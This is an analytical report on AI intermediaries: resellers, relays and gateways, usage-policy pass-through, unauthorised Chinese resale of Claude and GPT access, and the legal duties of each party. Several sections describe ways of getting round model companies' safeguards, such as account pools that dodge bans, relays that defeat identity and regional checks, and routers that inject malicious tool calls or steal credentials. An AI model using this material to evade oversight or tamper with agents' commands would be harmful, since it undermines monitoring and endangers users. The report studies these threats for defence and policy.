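Intermediaries that pass on the rules can copy the text or point to it. Both methods have weaknesses; a copy, for instance, can become outdated. Databricks, a data-platform company, keeps a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) in its documentation, saved on November 7, 2025. That copy restricts automating high-stakes "decisions" without human review, while the current policy restricts high-stakes "actions", explicitly including transactions and submissions. A customer who relied on the old copy to build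 an AI agent could miss the change most relevant to agents.

OpenRouter refers its users to the model companies' terms. ConductAtlas's analysis of OpenRouter's policy explains that the rules for a user can therefore change whenever a model company edits its own page, even if OpenRouter's text stays the same. This keeps the reference current, but someone who uses several models has to watch several companies' websites, which few people will do.

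The model company has little way to find out whether any of this has happened. Anthropic can ask for information about a customer's identity and use of the service, but its terms give it no general right to inspect the contracts the customer signs with others. The customer's duties in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement don't include allowing such an inspection either. OpenAI reserves the right to review or remove third-party apps that connect to ChatGPT, but expressly accepts no obligation to do so. Misuse may show up in the traffic, but the traffic won't show whether a landlord told an applicant about the AI.

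If Anthropic did find out, its strongest response would be to suspend Knack, which would also cut off every other Knack customer from Claude. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allows a narrower response for accounts that a customer has set up for its users. It lets OpenAI ask the customer to remove one user, and remove that user itself if the customer is slow to act. This works only where the user has an account that OpenAI can identify.

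### Licences that travel with the model

Makers of downloadable models have tried to make up for the lack of a contract by attaching the rules to the model. The image model Stable Diffusion was released in 2022 under the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, which forbids uses such as harming minors and giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, must provide a copy of the licence and include the use restrictions as an enforceable provision in any agreement of their own. The licence counts a hosted service as distribution, so a firm that offers the model through an API must pass on the restrictions too.

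A licence attached to a model file reaches further than an API contract because, if each firm follows it, the rules pass along with the file and bind the fifth firm in the chain as much as the first. The original developer may also be able to sue a user far down the chain for copyright infringement, though it's unsettled whether copyright protects model weights.

A licence for a downloadable model is harder to enforce than the terms for a hosted one. A model company can cut off access to a hosted model by closing the account, but a downloaded file keeps working after the licence ends. The company usually doesn't know who has the file, and it sees none of the requests.

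### The clause that California makes compulsory

California has written one pass-through term into law. The California AI Transparency Act (SB 942), which the governor signed in September 2024, covers companies that make generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users and offer them to the public in the state. These companies must place a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems produce, but not in text. The mark contains the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The companies must also offer a free tool that detects the mark.

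When the company licenses its system to another firm, the contract must require that firm to keep the system's ability to add the mark. If the company learns that the licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system.

The penalties fall mostly on the model company, which faces $5,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a licensee keeps using the model after losing its licence, the state's attorney general, or a city's or county's lawyers, can seek a court order and legal costs against it.

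An amendment, AB 853, became law in October 2025 and moved the start of these duties from January 1 to August 2, 2026. Under the same amendment, from January 1, 2027, websites that offer model weights for download may not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the required marks, and large online platforms must show users the origin data they find in content. Duties for makers of cameras and recorders begin in 2028.

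The Act fixes some weaknesses of an ordinary pass-through term. A model company can't omit the clause or negotiate it away, and the state can act against a licensee without having a contract with it. But the 96-hour period starts only when the company knows of the change, and the Act doesn't require it to check for changes. The compulsory clause also reaches only the direct licensee, who doesn't have to include it in contracts with other firms.

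The licensing clause also fits poorly with API access. An app maker that calls a hosted image model can't alter the system, so it can hardly remove the system's ability to add a mark. It can strip the mark from a finished picture, but the clause doesn't address that. OpenAI's voice terms forbid removing its markers, so on this point a private contract goes further than the statute.

### Cutting off coding tools

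Most of the public disputes over these terms have involved coding tools, which are among the heaviest users of models and often compete with the model companies' own products. *Anthropic Blocks Third-Party Claude Access, Cuts Competitor API Keys*, a summary of a VentureBeat report, lists several cases. Anthropic blocked the coding tool Windsurf in June 2025, amid press reports that OpenAI was about to buy it, and revoked OpenAI's own access that August. In January 2026 it stopped Elon Musk's company xAI from using Claude through the code editor Cursor. According to the summary, it did so because xAI was using Claude to train competing systems, which Anthropic's terms forbid.

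Anthropic also acted that January against tools such as OpenCode, which had imitated Claude Code so that people could use them on a Claude subscription. According to the same summary, a $200 monthly plan could cover agent use that would cost more than $1,000 at API prices.

The rules then changed several times in a few months. Engineer's Codex reports that in February Anthropic's documentation was changed to ban the use of subscription logins in any other product. After an outcry, Anthropic said that nothing was changing. But on the first weekend of April, Claude subscriptions stopped covering outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) explained that people could still use Claude in those tools but had to pay separately. The Decoder (2026) reported that affected subscribers received a one-time credit worth a month's subscription.

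In May, Anthropic announced that subscriptions would cover outside tools again, with a separate monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that OpenAI was using the dispute to attract heavy users to its own coding tool, Codex. Anthropic paused the plan on June 15, and its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) states that use through third-party apps still draws on the ordinary subscription limits. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page nevertheless forbids outside developers from offering a Claude.ai login in their apps or sending users' requests through subscription credentials, so it may be unclear to subscribers which third-party tools they can still use.

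The April change was mainly commercial. A flat monthly price that covers a person typing a few questions does not cover an agent running all night. Anthropic continued to serve the same models to the same tools for customers who paid by use, so it probably did not think the tools were dangerous. Its Commercial Terms also explicitly allow it to suspend a customer for financial reasons, when providing the service would become materially more expensive.

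The safety argument is stronger for the rule in Anthropic's Usage Policy that forbids services from misrepresenting which product is sending a request. A model company that can't tell its own app from an imitation will find it harder to spot unusual behaviour, and a shared subscription hides which person is sending a request. The argument is weaker against a hobbyist who runs an open-source agent on a personal account, because Anthropic then knows whose account it is.

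OpenAI says it bans the use of its outputs to train other models because a new model can acquire the capabilities without the safeguards. That risk is real, but the ban covers only models meant as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI's, and a model that does a different job may lack safeguards too. In OpenAI's favour, a close substitute for a frontier model is also the kind most likely to be dangerous without safeguards. The ban protects OpenAI's business whether or not that justifies its scope.

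Critics of Anthropic's limits object first to the cost. The Next Web (2026) reported that thousands of users faced increases of up to 50 times their previous monthly bills. OpenClaw's creator, who had by then joined OpenAI and was hardly neutral, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. Anthropic never promised to subsidise other people's software, and a price that covers the computing is not unfair in itself.

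The complaint about unpredictability is harder to answer. A developer who followed Anthropic's announcements from February to June would have rebuilt the same login screen more than once. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce its credential rules without notice, and under its Commercial Terms it owes a suspended customer nothing for lost business. It also sells Claude Code to the same programmers who might buy the outside tools, so even a justified cut-off can look like an attack on a competitor.

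## The unauthorised resale of access to Claude and GPT

The gap between subscription and API prices, which led to the dispute over coding tools, also contributes to a trade in resold access. The sellers, called relays, serve mostly people in China, where neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models.

Unauthorised resellers make little effort to hide. They advertise on GitHub, the shopping site Taobao and the messaging app Telegram, and take payment in yuan. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes a Beijing office building where about six tenants resell access for a living. That figure comes from one occupant of the building, according to The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

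### Who buys, and at what price

Most buyers appear to be ordinary users. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* lists professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists, and describes a market that extends far beyond the few AI companies that worry Washington. Engineers and academics in China told WIRED they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*. Some buyers want answers in bulk for distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the output of a stronger one.

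Relays are also very cheap. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, ranked 49 of them for the website Vectoral and found median discounts of 94% to 98% at the ten cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. Lenhard converts this to "roughly $0.13 of usage per $1 spent", which mistakes yuan for dollars and inverts the ratio. The package costs 0.13 yuan, or about two US cents, for each dollar of usage at official prices.

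Other estimates of the discount are smaller. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), an investigation by the identity-security company Okta, reports discounts of up to 70–90% off subscription prices. The lowest price ChinaTalk reports is a tenth of the official price.

A relay can offer some of this discount without stealing anything. If a $200 subscription covers $1,000 of use at API prices, as in the dispute over coding tools, a relay could charge 80% less than the API price and break even. A 97% discount probably depends on free credit or on charging the use to someone else, unless the relay is secretly substituting a cheaper model. Okta found services running on cloud companies' promotional credits, and criminals reselling stolen logins and API keys. One software architect was billed $25,000 for use he had not authorised. Another organisation's bill reached nearly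 $1 million before it contained the fraud.

### From account suppliers to customers

Lenhard divides the trade into four layers. Merchants, at the top, sell ready-made accounts and payment cards to fund them. Account pools combine dozens or hundreds of accounts and switch to another account when a model company flags one. Relays buy from the pools, add billing and customer support in Chinese, and compete on price. Customers, at the bottom, only have to enter the relay's address in software they already use.

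Many operators run both a pool and a relay, but hardly any run the whole chain, according to an analysis quoted on the link blog skybrian. If a model company shuts down one operator, a replacement can still buy from its suppliers and sell to its customers.

The software developer Willison (2026) points out that Lenhard's main source was a Chinese forum thread. The advertised prices are easier to trust than the thread's stories of fortunes made from distillation, because anyone can look up a price.

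### How many relays there are

The largest count of relay servers comes from the internet security firm Team Cymru. It confirmed 10,867 in eight days of scanning data, and its total later grew to more than 80,000. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives the larger number in the headline and the smaller one in the text. The breakdown by software covers only the first 10,867.

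These are counts of servers, and one seller can run many. They are also a poor guide to the number of customers. In one cluster, Team Cymru saw over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connect to 304 relays, or about 13 per relay, though many people can share an address. A configuration error at a service called Poison Claude let Okta see that the service had nearly 900 active users.

Nearly all of Team Cymru's first 10,867 relays ran sub2api or its predecessor, Claude Relay Service, while almost every relay Lenhard examined ran one-api or new-api. Sub2api turns subscriptions into API access, which suits a pool of accounts, and one-api would suit the shop that customers see. The two may therefore have been looking at different layers of the resale business. If so, Team Cymru's total could leave out many shops.

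Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API and uploaded 58 times as much data as they downloaded. Markovic writes that this could fit large-scale automated querying, but Team Cymru couldn't read the requests, so it couldn't confirm distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train another model. Someone doing that would want large downloads. Ordinary coding agents could produce the same upload-heavy pattern, because they resend files and earlier exchanges at each step.

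### Which safeguards stop working

Refusals trained into the model and filters on single requests keep working when many people share one account. According to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, staff at the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable because its safeguards got in the way. They switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

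Safeguards that depend on knowing the customer are much less effective. An identity check covers whoever opened the account, not the relay's customers. The cryptocurrency-tracing firm Chainalysis surveyed 100 such services for *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, so some customers may not even leave a bank record. Regional limits fail in the same way, because the model company sees only the relay's location and the country where the account was registered. For the same reason, it can't apply Anthropic's ownership test to the real user.

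Unauthorised resale also makes accounts harder to monitor. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks involving AI, warns that mixed traffic can hide malicious activity. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* describes a network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

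When a relay pools hundreds of accounts, banning one does not stop the person who misused it, because the relay sends that person's next request through another. OpenAI can cut off a whole organisation, which is a severe penalty for an app maker, but a relay would lose only one of its accounts.

Some relays use stolen API keys, which can also direct suspicion at the wrong party. Anthropic reports that criminals it links to the ShinyHunters hacking group used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account's records would have pointed first to the company that owned the key.

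Anthropic now tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation and act against them together. When it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity and ban accounts that don't provide it. But the analysis on skybrian describes agents who recruit real people in poorer countries to pass such checks in person. Good checks may therefore raise relays' costs more than they reduce their number.

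### Anthropic's allegations of September 2026

In the same report, Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi chatbot, of using Claude to answer some customers who thought they were using Kimi. Anthropic said Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It said Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models.

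Anthropic similarly alleges that DeepSeek picked out users of certain coding tools and sent some of their requests to Claude. Xiaomi allegedly gave its customers answers from its own model, but later replayed their saved conversations to Claude to produce training data.

In the report, Anthropic also accuses two companies of using relays as a source of data. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to set up a relay that offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax or any other Chinese developer. SenseTime allegedly bought conversations with Claude from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that logged their users' traffic. If this is true, some relays can afford to sell access below cost because they also sell their customers' conversations.

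Many of the people whose requests reached Anthropic probably did not know it. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company entered the internal code and working credentials of several Chinese firms into what looked like Kimi. Another user, who Anthropic believes is likely affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about one person.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of holding 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The scale has since grown. The September report attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot alone between May and July, and 151 million to Alibaba.

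The evidence comes from Anthropic's own systems, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic can see what an account sent but has to infer who was behind the account. It says it made these attributions with high confidence. It also says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers about the forwarding.

Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek didn't answer a request sent outside office hours, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). China's commerce ministry has called the US government's distillation charges baseless in fact and law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). In an earlier statement, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the ministry also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Anthropic's head of threat research told Bloomberg that Anthropic distils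 models too, and objects to others doing it without permission. None of these replies addresses the claim that companies diverted their customers' requests.

### What lawful firms owe

Lawful companies unintentionally supply much of this trade. Poison Claude used $100 promotional credits from AWS. Start-up programmes offer larger credits, up to $350,000 from Google and up to $100,000 from Anthropic. App makers are also targets. In one month, Okta recorded more than 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for an AI video company's free trial, from only 251 internet addresses. According to Lenhard, a customer-support chatbot without strict limits can end up answering a relay's customers at the app maker's expense.

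Authorised resellers and app makers have a contractual reason to check who their customers are, because Anthropic's regional policy applies to their users too, but the contracts don't settle how thorough the check should be. A sensible rule would base that on how much the customer could take. A company that gives a start-up $350,000 of computing can afford to confirm that the start-up exists. The same check would be excessive for somebody who has prepaid $5, and it would make every small customer hand over identity documents that the seller then has to protect.

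Cloud providers have a particularly strong duty to check for unauthorised resale. On Amazon's Bedrock, the model company can't access the customer's account, so AWS is better placed to notice that one person has opened fifty accounts to collect fifty credits. Teichmann's control and capability principles both support placing this duty on the cloud provider.

Firms further down the chain can limit the damage. Kirk recommends spending caps on API keys, limits on the network addresses that may use them, and passkeys, which replace passwords with a credential stored on a device. Okta hadn't seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud campaign it tracked, but Okta sells identity products, and fraudsters may have gone to sites that don't require passkeys.

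Willison argues that model companies should offer strict spending caps, so that a key stops working once its charges reach a limit the customer has chosen. This seems fair, because a small app maker can't watch its account all night, while the model company measures every request to bill for it.

### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

In December 2024 Microsoft filed a civil suit in a federal court in Virginia against a group it later named Storm-2139. Microsoft alleged that the group had used stolen customer credentials to enter its Azure OpenAI Service, bypassed the service's protections and sold access to others. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation.

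In February 2025 Microsoft amended the complaint to name four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals. The seizure was probably the most useful result, since an American judgment for damages is hard to collect from people abroad.

Microsoft sorted the members of Storm-2139 into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users. It therefore treated building the tools as part of the wrongdoing. But these tools bypassed a service's protections, so the case is a poor precedent against developers of general-purpose gateways.

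### What authors of gateway software owe

One-api and new-api store a set of API keys, choose one for each request and track each user's spending. Lenhard and Willison both consider them legitimate. A company can use them to share its own accounts among staff and set a budget for each team. The security firm SOCRadar calls them dual-use but notes that relay operators use them heavily. Researchers at CISPA, a German cybersecurity centre, audited 17 unofficial API services and found that 11 ran on one of the two.

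The case that these tools' authors owe nothing is that they can't control how their code is used. A volunteer who publishes code can't see who installs it or switch off a copy. The volunteer can foresee that some people will misuse it, but so can anyone who writes a web server. A duty based on foresight alone would also cover LiteLLM, which lawful developers use for much the same job. This defence works well for one-api.

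It works less well for sub2api. Markovic reports that the project's page lists 26 commercial sponsors. Fifteen sell model access through relays, two sell accounts for AI services, and seven sell residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from home internet connections. An author who displays those sponsors can hardly claim not to know about the trade. Anthropic also expressly forbids converting subscriptions into API access for paying customers.

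New-api is harder to judge because its main addition to one-api is a way for customers to pay, which relays and authorised resellers both need. Lenhard found one-api about four times as often as new-api among relays, so most relays don't seem to choose their software for the payment feature.

The opposite argument is that authors become responsible once illicit use of their software is common, whatever they intended. That would make an author's duties depend on what strangers do. Withdrawing the code would also achieve little, because sub2api alone has more than 8,000 forks, which are copies that others can develop separately.

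American copyright law offers a better test. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders, because they had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it held that Grokster, a file-sharing company, could be liable because it had promoted infringement. Breaking a model company's terms isn't copyright infringement, so the cases don't apply directly, but gateways can be judged by the same distinction between selling a product with lawful uses and promoting its misuse. A developer of a general gateway owes its users reasonable care in keeping the code secure. A developer who takes relay sellers' money, or adds features to help them escape detection, is taking part in their business and should share responsibility for it.

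### American measures and the effect of regional bans

Dagher, Xiao and Feldman argue that the US government already has the tools to pursue resellers. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, proposes using several against companies that distil American models. These include the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, and a new sanctions order under emergency economic powers. A separate article in Lawfare adds criminal prosecution under export-control law, but warns that such measures can't counter Chinese incentives such as Beijing's vouchers for computing.

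In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using Claude Fable to build its Kimi K3 model and threatened sanctions (Semafor, *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, 2026). Two days later, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the administration was nearly certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List.

Controls that list firms by name work better against a company like Moonshot than against a relay, which can quickly reopen under another name. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, criticises controls built around named firms and countries for this reason, and urges policymakers to cover the whole market, including subsidiaries and resellers.

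Prosecutors would also have to identify which law a reseller broke. Chainalysis attributes the ban on Chinese users to the US government, while Dagher, Xiao and Feldman attribute it to the model companies. Anthropic's regional policy supports the second explanation. A student in Beijing who buys from a relay may only be helping to break a company's terms, but a relay that uses stolen cards or keys commits fraud wherever its customers live.

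The government briefly imposed its own ban on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to shut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Checking the nationality of a relay's customers would have been even harder for Anthropic than checking that of its direct customers.

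Regional bans may create much of the market. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk argues that blocking the official channel leads people to less visible ones, with weaker accountability, more leaked data and a stronger incentive to sell logs. Anthropic's allegations about SenseTime fit that prediction. Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rise in the days after American companies release new models. It can't confirm the cause, but people who only wanted a lower price would have less reason to buy so quickly.

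Relays are cheap because of free credits, flat-rate subscriptions and theft, not because of the ban. Developers in countries where Claude is on sale may also want a 95% discount. If Anthropic opened to China at its normal prices, many relay customers would probably keep using relays.

If Anthropic sold to vetted universities and companies in China, some buyers would return to accounts in their real names, which Anthropic could monitor and ban individually. Its reason for excluding Chinese-owned companies would remain, since the Chinese government could still compel them to share data. Anthropic would also lose a simple ground for closing accounts, because the current ban on sales to China lets it close one without having to prove distillation.

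## What a middleman can read and alter

Relays break the model companies' rules, and they can also cheat their own customers. A lawful gateway could cheat its customers too, because it also handles every message in readable form.

Encryption protects web traffic between two computers. When an app uses a gateway, its encrypted connection ends at the gateway, not at the model company. The gateway decrypts the request, chooses where to send it and opens a new encrypted connection to the model company. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the whole exchange, including any passwords or keys, therefore exists in plain text inside the gateway.

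The gateway doesn't have to break encryption to do this. It has to read part of the request to forward it, and the customer agreed to that by entering the gateway's address. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, argue that this consent covers reading the traffic but not changing the response, a distinction ordinary software doesn't enforce.

An altered answer is most dangerous when an agent acts on it. A coding agent follows tool calls, which are structured instructions from the model to, for example, run a command or install a package. If a gateway changes a tool call, the agent runs the changed version. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that a request may pass through several gateways and that the customer usually chooses only the first.

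### The router study

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers, another name for gateways. They bought access to 28 from shops on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to the blog post *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, they registered an account with each, ran a coding agent through it in an isolated environment and carried out every tool call it returned. They also exposed planted AWS keys, which they monitored for use, and a planted private key to a cryptocurrency wallet to the routers.

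One of the paid routers (3.6%) and eight of the free ones (2%) inserted malicious code. Seventeen free routers (about 4%) used the AWS keys, and one router emptied the wallet. These rates are minimums, because two of the nine routers that inserted code did so only under certain conditions, which a short test could miss, and a router that only stored the credentials would have left no trace.

The figure for paid routers is based on one case in a sample of 28, so the true rate among similar sellers could be anywhere from a fraction of 1% to about 18%. The study also doesn't show that paid routers are less likely to misuse credentials. If they misused credentials as often as the free routers did, there would still be about a 30% chance of finding no cases in a sample of 28.

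The rates are weak evidence about established gateways. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, as *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes. An anonymous operator giving away access has less to lose than a company such as OpenRouter or Vercel, which has a reputation and paying customers to protect. But an established gateway holds the same plain text, so a dishonest employee or an intruder could do the same damage. Attackers who put malicious code into LiteLLM in March 2026 gained that kind of access.

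An honest gateway can also depend on a bad supplier. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected relays as decoys, and other people's services began sending traffic through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens, the word fragments model companies use to measure usage. The traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions, 401 of which ran without a person approving each command. A gateway that buys access from other resellers therefore needs to know who those resellers are.

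Liu and colleagues tested three defences on the user's side: a gate that blocks tool calls unless a rule allows them, a screen for unusual tool calls, and a log that nobody can edit. Xie and colleagues report that Liu's study found ways around each of them. The underlying problem is that the user's software can inspect a command but can't tell whether the model wrote it. These defences also can't protect a password that the gateway has already read.

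A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found no malicious code in 3,332 answers from relays, screened in October 2026. But its requests were harmless one-offs that contained no secrets and ran no tools, so they would not have triggered a router set to act only in valuable sessions. The sellers tested also all had English websites and took cards or PayPal, so the sample probably left out the least reputable part of the market.

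### Selling one model and serving another

A reseller can also cheat by charging for an expensive model and serving a cheaper one. This is hard to prove from the answers alone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest seller may recognise test questions or mix genuine answers with substitutes. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a statistical check, but running it requires a copy of the genuine model. Closed models such as Claude and GPT can't be checked this way, so auditors have to buy official access and compare the answers.

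Three audits published in 2026 examined middlemen. *Real Money, Fake Models*, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that get round regional limits and don't disclose their suppliers. It found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested three. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, by Lin, Wan and colleagues, audited ten commercial gateways. Wu and colleagues compared 20 relays with the official services.

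| | Zhang and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers tested | 3 popular shadow APIs | 10 commercial gateways | 20 relays, half of them cheaper than the official price |
| Models | 8 from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek | Several from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 |
| Test | Matched answers to a library of known models' answers | Trained classifiers on official answers | Asked questions that the real model gets right and cheaper ones often miss |
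| Main result | 11 of 24 seller-and-model pairs failed | 13% to 97% of "GPT-5" answers matched GPT-5, against 97% for the official service | Answers differed from official ones at 7 of 10 cheap relays and 2 of 10 others |

None of the auditors could see which model had run. Some of the failures Zhang and colleagues found look like fraud. One seller charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. In four of the 11 failures, however, the answers matched a larger or newer model than the one on sale, so cheating seems a less likely explanation.

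At two sellers, "GPT-5" resembled another small model, GLM-4-9B, yet scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A model that small should have done far worse. Either the identification method picked the wrong model, or the sellers sent different requests to different models. The method was right 96% of the time in a controlled trial, so the failed identity checks are good evidence that something differed, but weaker evidence of which model the customer received.

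A seller can also serve the right model badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three shadow APIs, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84% to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers had cut back the model's reasoning to save money. The drop was nearly identical at all three, which could also mean that they share a supplier.

Hidden instructions are another possible cause. Wu and colleagues found five relays that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. One question that OpenAI counted as 36 tokens came to more than 4,400 at three relays. The relays may have added a long system prompt or inflated the count. At one of the five, account records showed that the customer paid for the extra tokens. Four relays also returned tool calls after the researchers told the model not to make any.

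Choosing a more expensive seller is not a reliable defence. Wu and colleagues found a gap between cheap relays and the rest, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and lost accuracy. A single test isn't enough either. When Wu and colleagues repeated theirs 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 verdicts changed. In a simulation, they replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of a related model, GPT-6 Luna, and their test detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

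Resold models gave more harmful answers than the official versions in some tests and less harmful answers in others. Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests using known methods for getting round refusals, and scored how harmful the answers were. In one test, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the three resold versions about 0.67. In another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 officially and 0.04 at one reseller. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a safer model, since a weaker one may fail to understand a disguised request. An app maker that tests its product on the official service and then switches to a reseller can't assume the results still hold.

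These results don't apply to every gateway. Zhang and colleagues excluded cloud hosts and services that disclose their routes, such as OpenRouter. In Lin and colleagues' audit, five of the nine gateways that sold GPT-5 matched it at least 89% of the time.

### The Chat & Ask AI leak

An intermediary can expose its customers' messages without intending to cheat them. Chat & Ask AI, a wrapper made by Codeway, lets people choose between models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and has a claimed user base of more than 50 million. In early 2026 a security researcher known as Harry found that outsiders could read its database. By Harry's count, reported in 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, the accessible data included 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Harry downloaded a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users, some of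 whom had asked about suicide.

The cause was a badly configured account with Firebase, Google's service for storing app data. According to 404 Media, anyone could easily register as an "authenticated" user and reach the stored files. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) calls this a well-known mistake and says Codeway reportedly fixed it within hours of hearing about it. Harry found the same flaw in 103 of 200 iPhone apps.

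The wrapper kept its own copy of each conversation, along with the user's settings, so the data could leak without anyone breaking into OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A model company couldn't have prevented the leak even by deleting its own records immediately.

### Confidentiality, faithful transmission and honest naming

Customers can't see inside an intermediary's servers, and the audits show that even a crude substitution takes a lot of work to catch. The intermediary already knows what it stores, changes and serves, so it should bear the duties.

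Every intermediary that receives the text has a duty of confidentiality. Each should keep no more than it needs, protect what it keeps, and say who else receives the text. Codeway could have avoided much of the harm by storing less.

How faithfully a middleman must pass on a request depends on what the customer is buying. A recipe app may rewrite a request, because its instructions to the model are part of the product. A gateway that sells plain access to Claude has no such reason. It may convert formats, or switch to a backup model if the customer has agreed to that, but it shouldn't add instructions or override a ban on tools without saying so.

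Anyone who uses a model's name to sell a product must be honest about which model they serve. A recipe app that has never named its model can switch to another without telling its users. A relay that advertises Claude Opus 5 must serve that model and must not reduce its reasoning to save money. The same duty would apply to Moonshot if, as Anthropic alleges, it used Claude to answer Kimi customers.

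### Data protection along the chain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already makes confidentiality binding when messages contain personal data, and it assigns duties by role. Suppose a bank buys a customer-service chatbot from a software vendor, which reaches Claude through a gateway. The bank is the controller and has the main responsibility, because it decides why and how to use its customers' data. The vendor is a processor because it handles the data on the bank's behalf. The gateway and Anthropic are sub-processors.

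The vendor needs the bank's written authorisation before it brings in the gateway as a sub-processor. It must impose the same data protection duties on the gateway by contract, and it remains liable to the bank if the gateway fails to meet them. The gateway has to do the same with Anthropic. These requirements apply each time a processor brings in another, whereas California's compulsory licence clause reaches only the first licensee.

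The company behind a consumer app usually isn't handling data on behalf of a client such as a bank. Codeway decided what Chat & Ask AI would store, which would make Codeway the data controller for any users in the EU, with a direct duty to keep their messages secure.

These roles depend on what a firm actually does. A processor that uses prompts for its own purposes, such as training a model, becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. That requirement complicates OpenRouter's 1% discount for customers who let it use their prompts, because a business can't simply agree on behalf of the people whose data it sends. A model company that keeps traffic to look for misuse is harder to classify, since it does so partly to protect itself.

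Controllers may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. Customers couldn't verify who ran 15 of the 17 shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues identified, and four of the 17 had closed by the time their audit appeared. A European firm that sends personal data through such a seller can hardly meet the requirement, even if the seller never misuses the data.

The firm also has to check each service that handles a request separately. As *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* notes, a model company's promise to keep nothing doesn't cover a gateway's logs. OpenRouter, for example, keeps data about each request even when it doesn't store the text.

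### Whose API key

In *Who holds the keys?*, Webber, a lawyer at a software company, notes that vendors often use their own API key to reach the model company. Webber thinks the legal position is harder when customers supply their own keys.

If the bank uses its own key, it has its own contract with Anthropic. Anthropic is then probably the bank's direct processor, and the vendor no longer has to answer for Anthropic's failures. The bank also has to choose the retention settings. The vendor remains a processor if the prompts pass through its servers. If its software runs entirely on the bank's machines and sends nothing back, the vendor may not be a processor.

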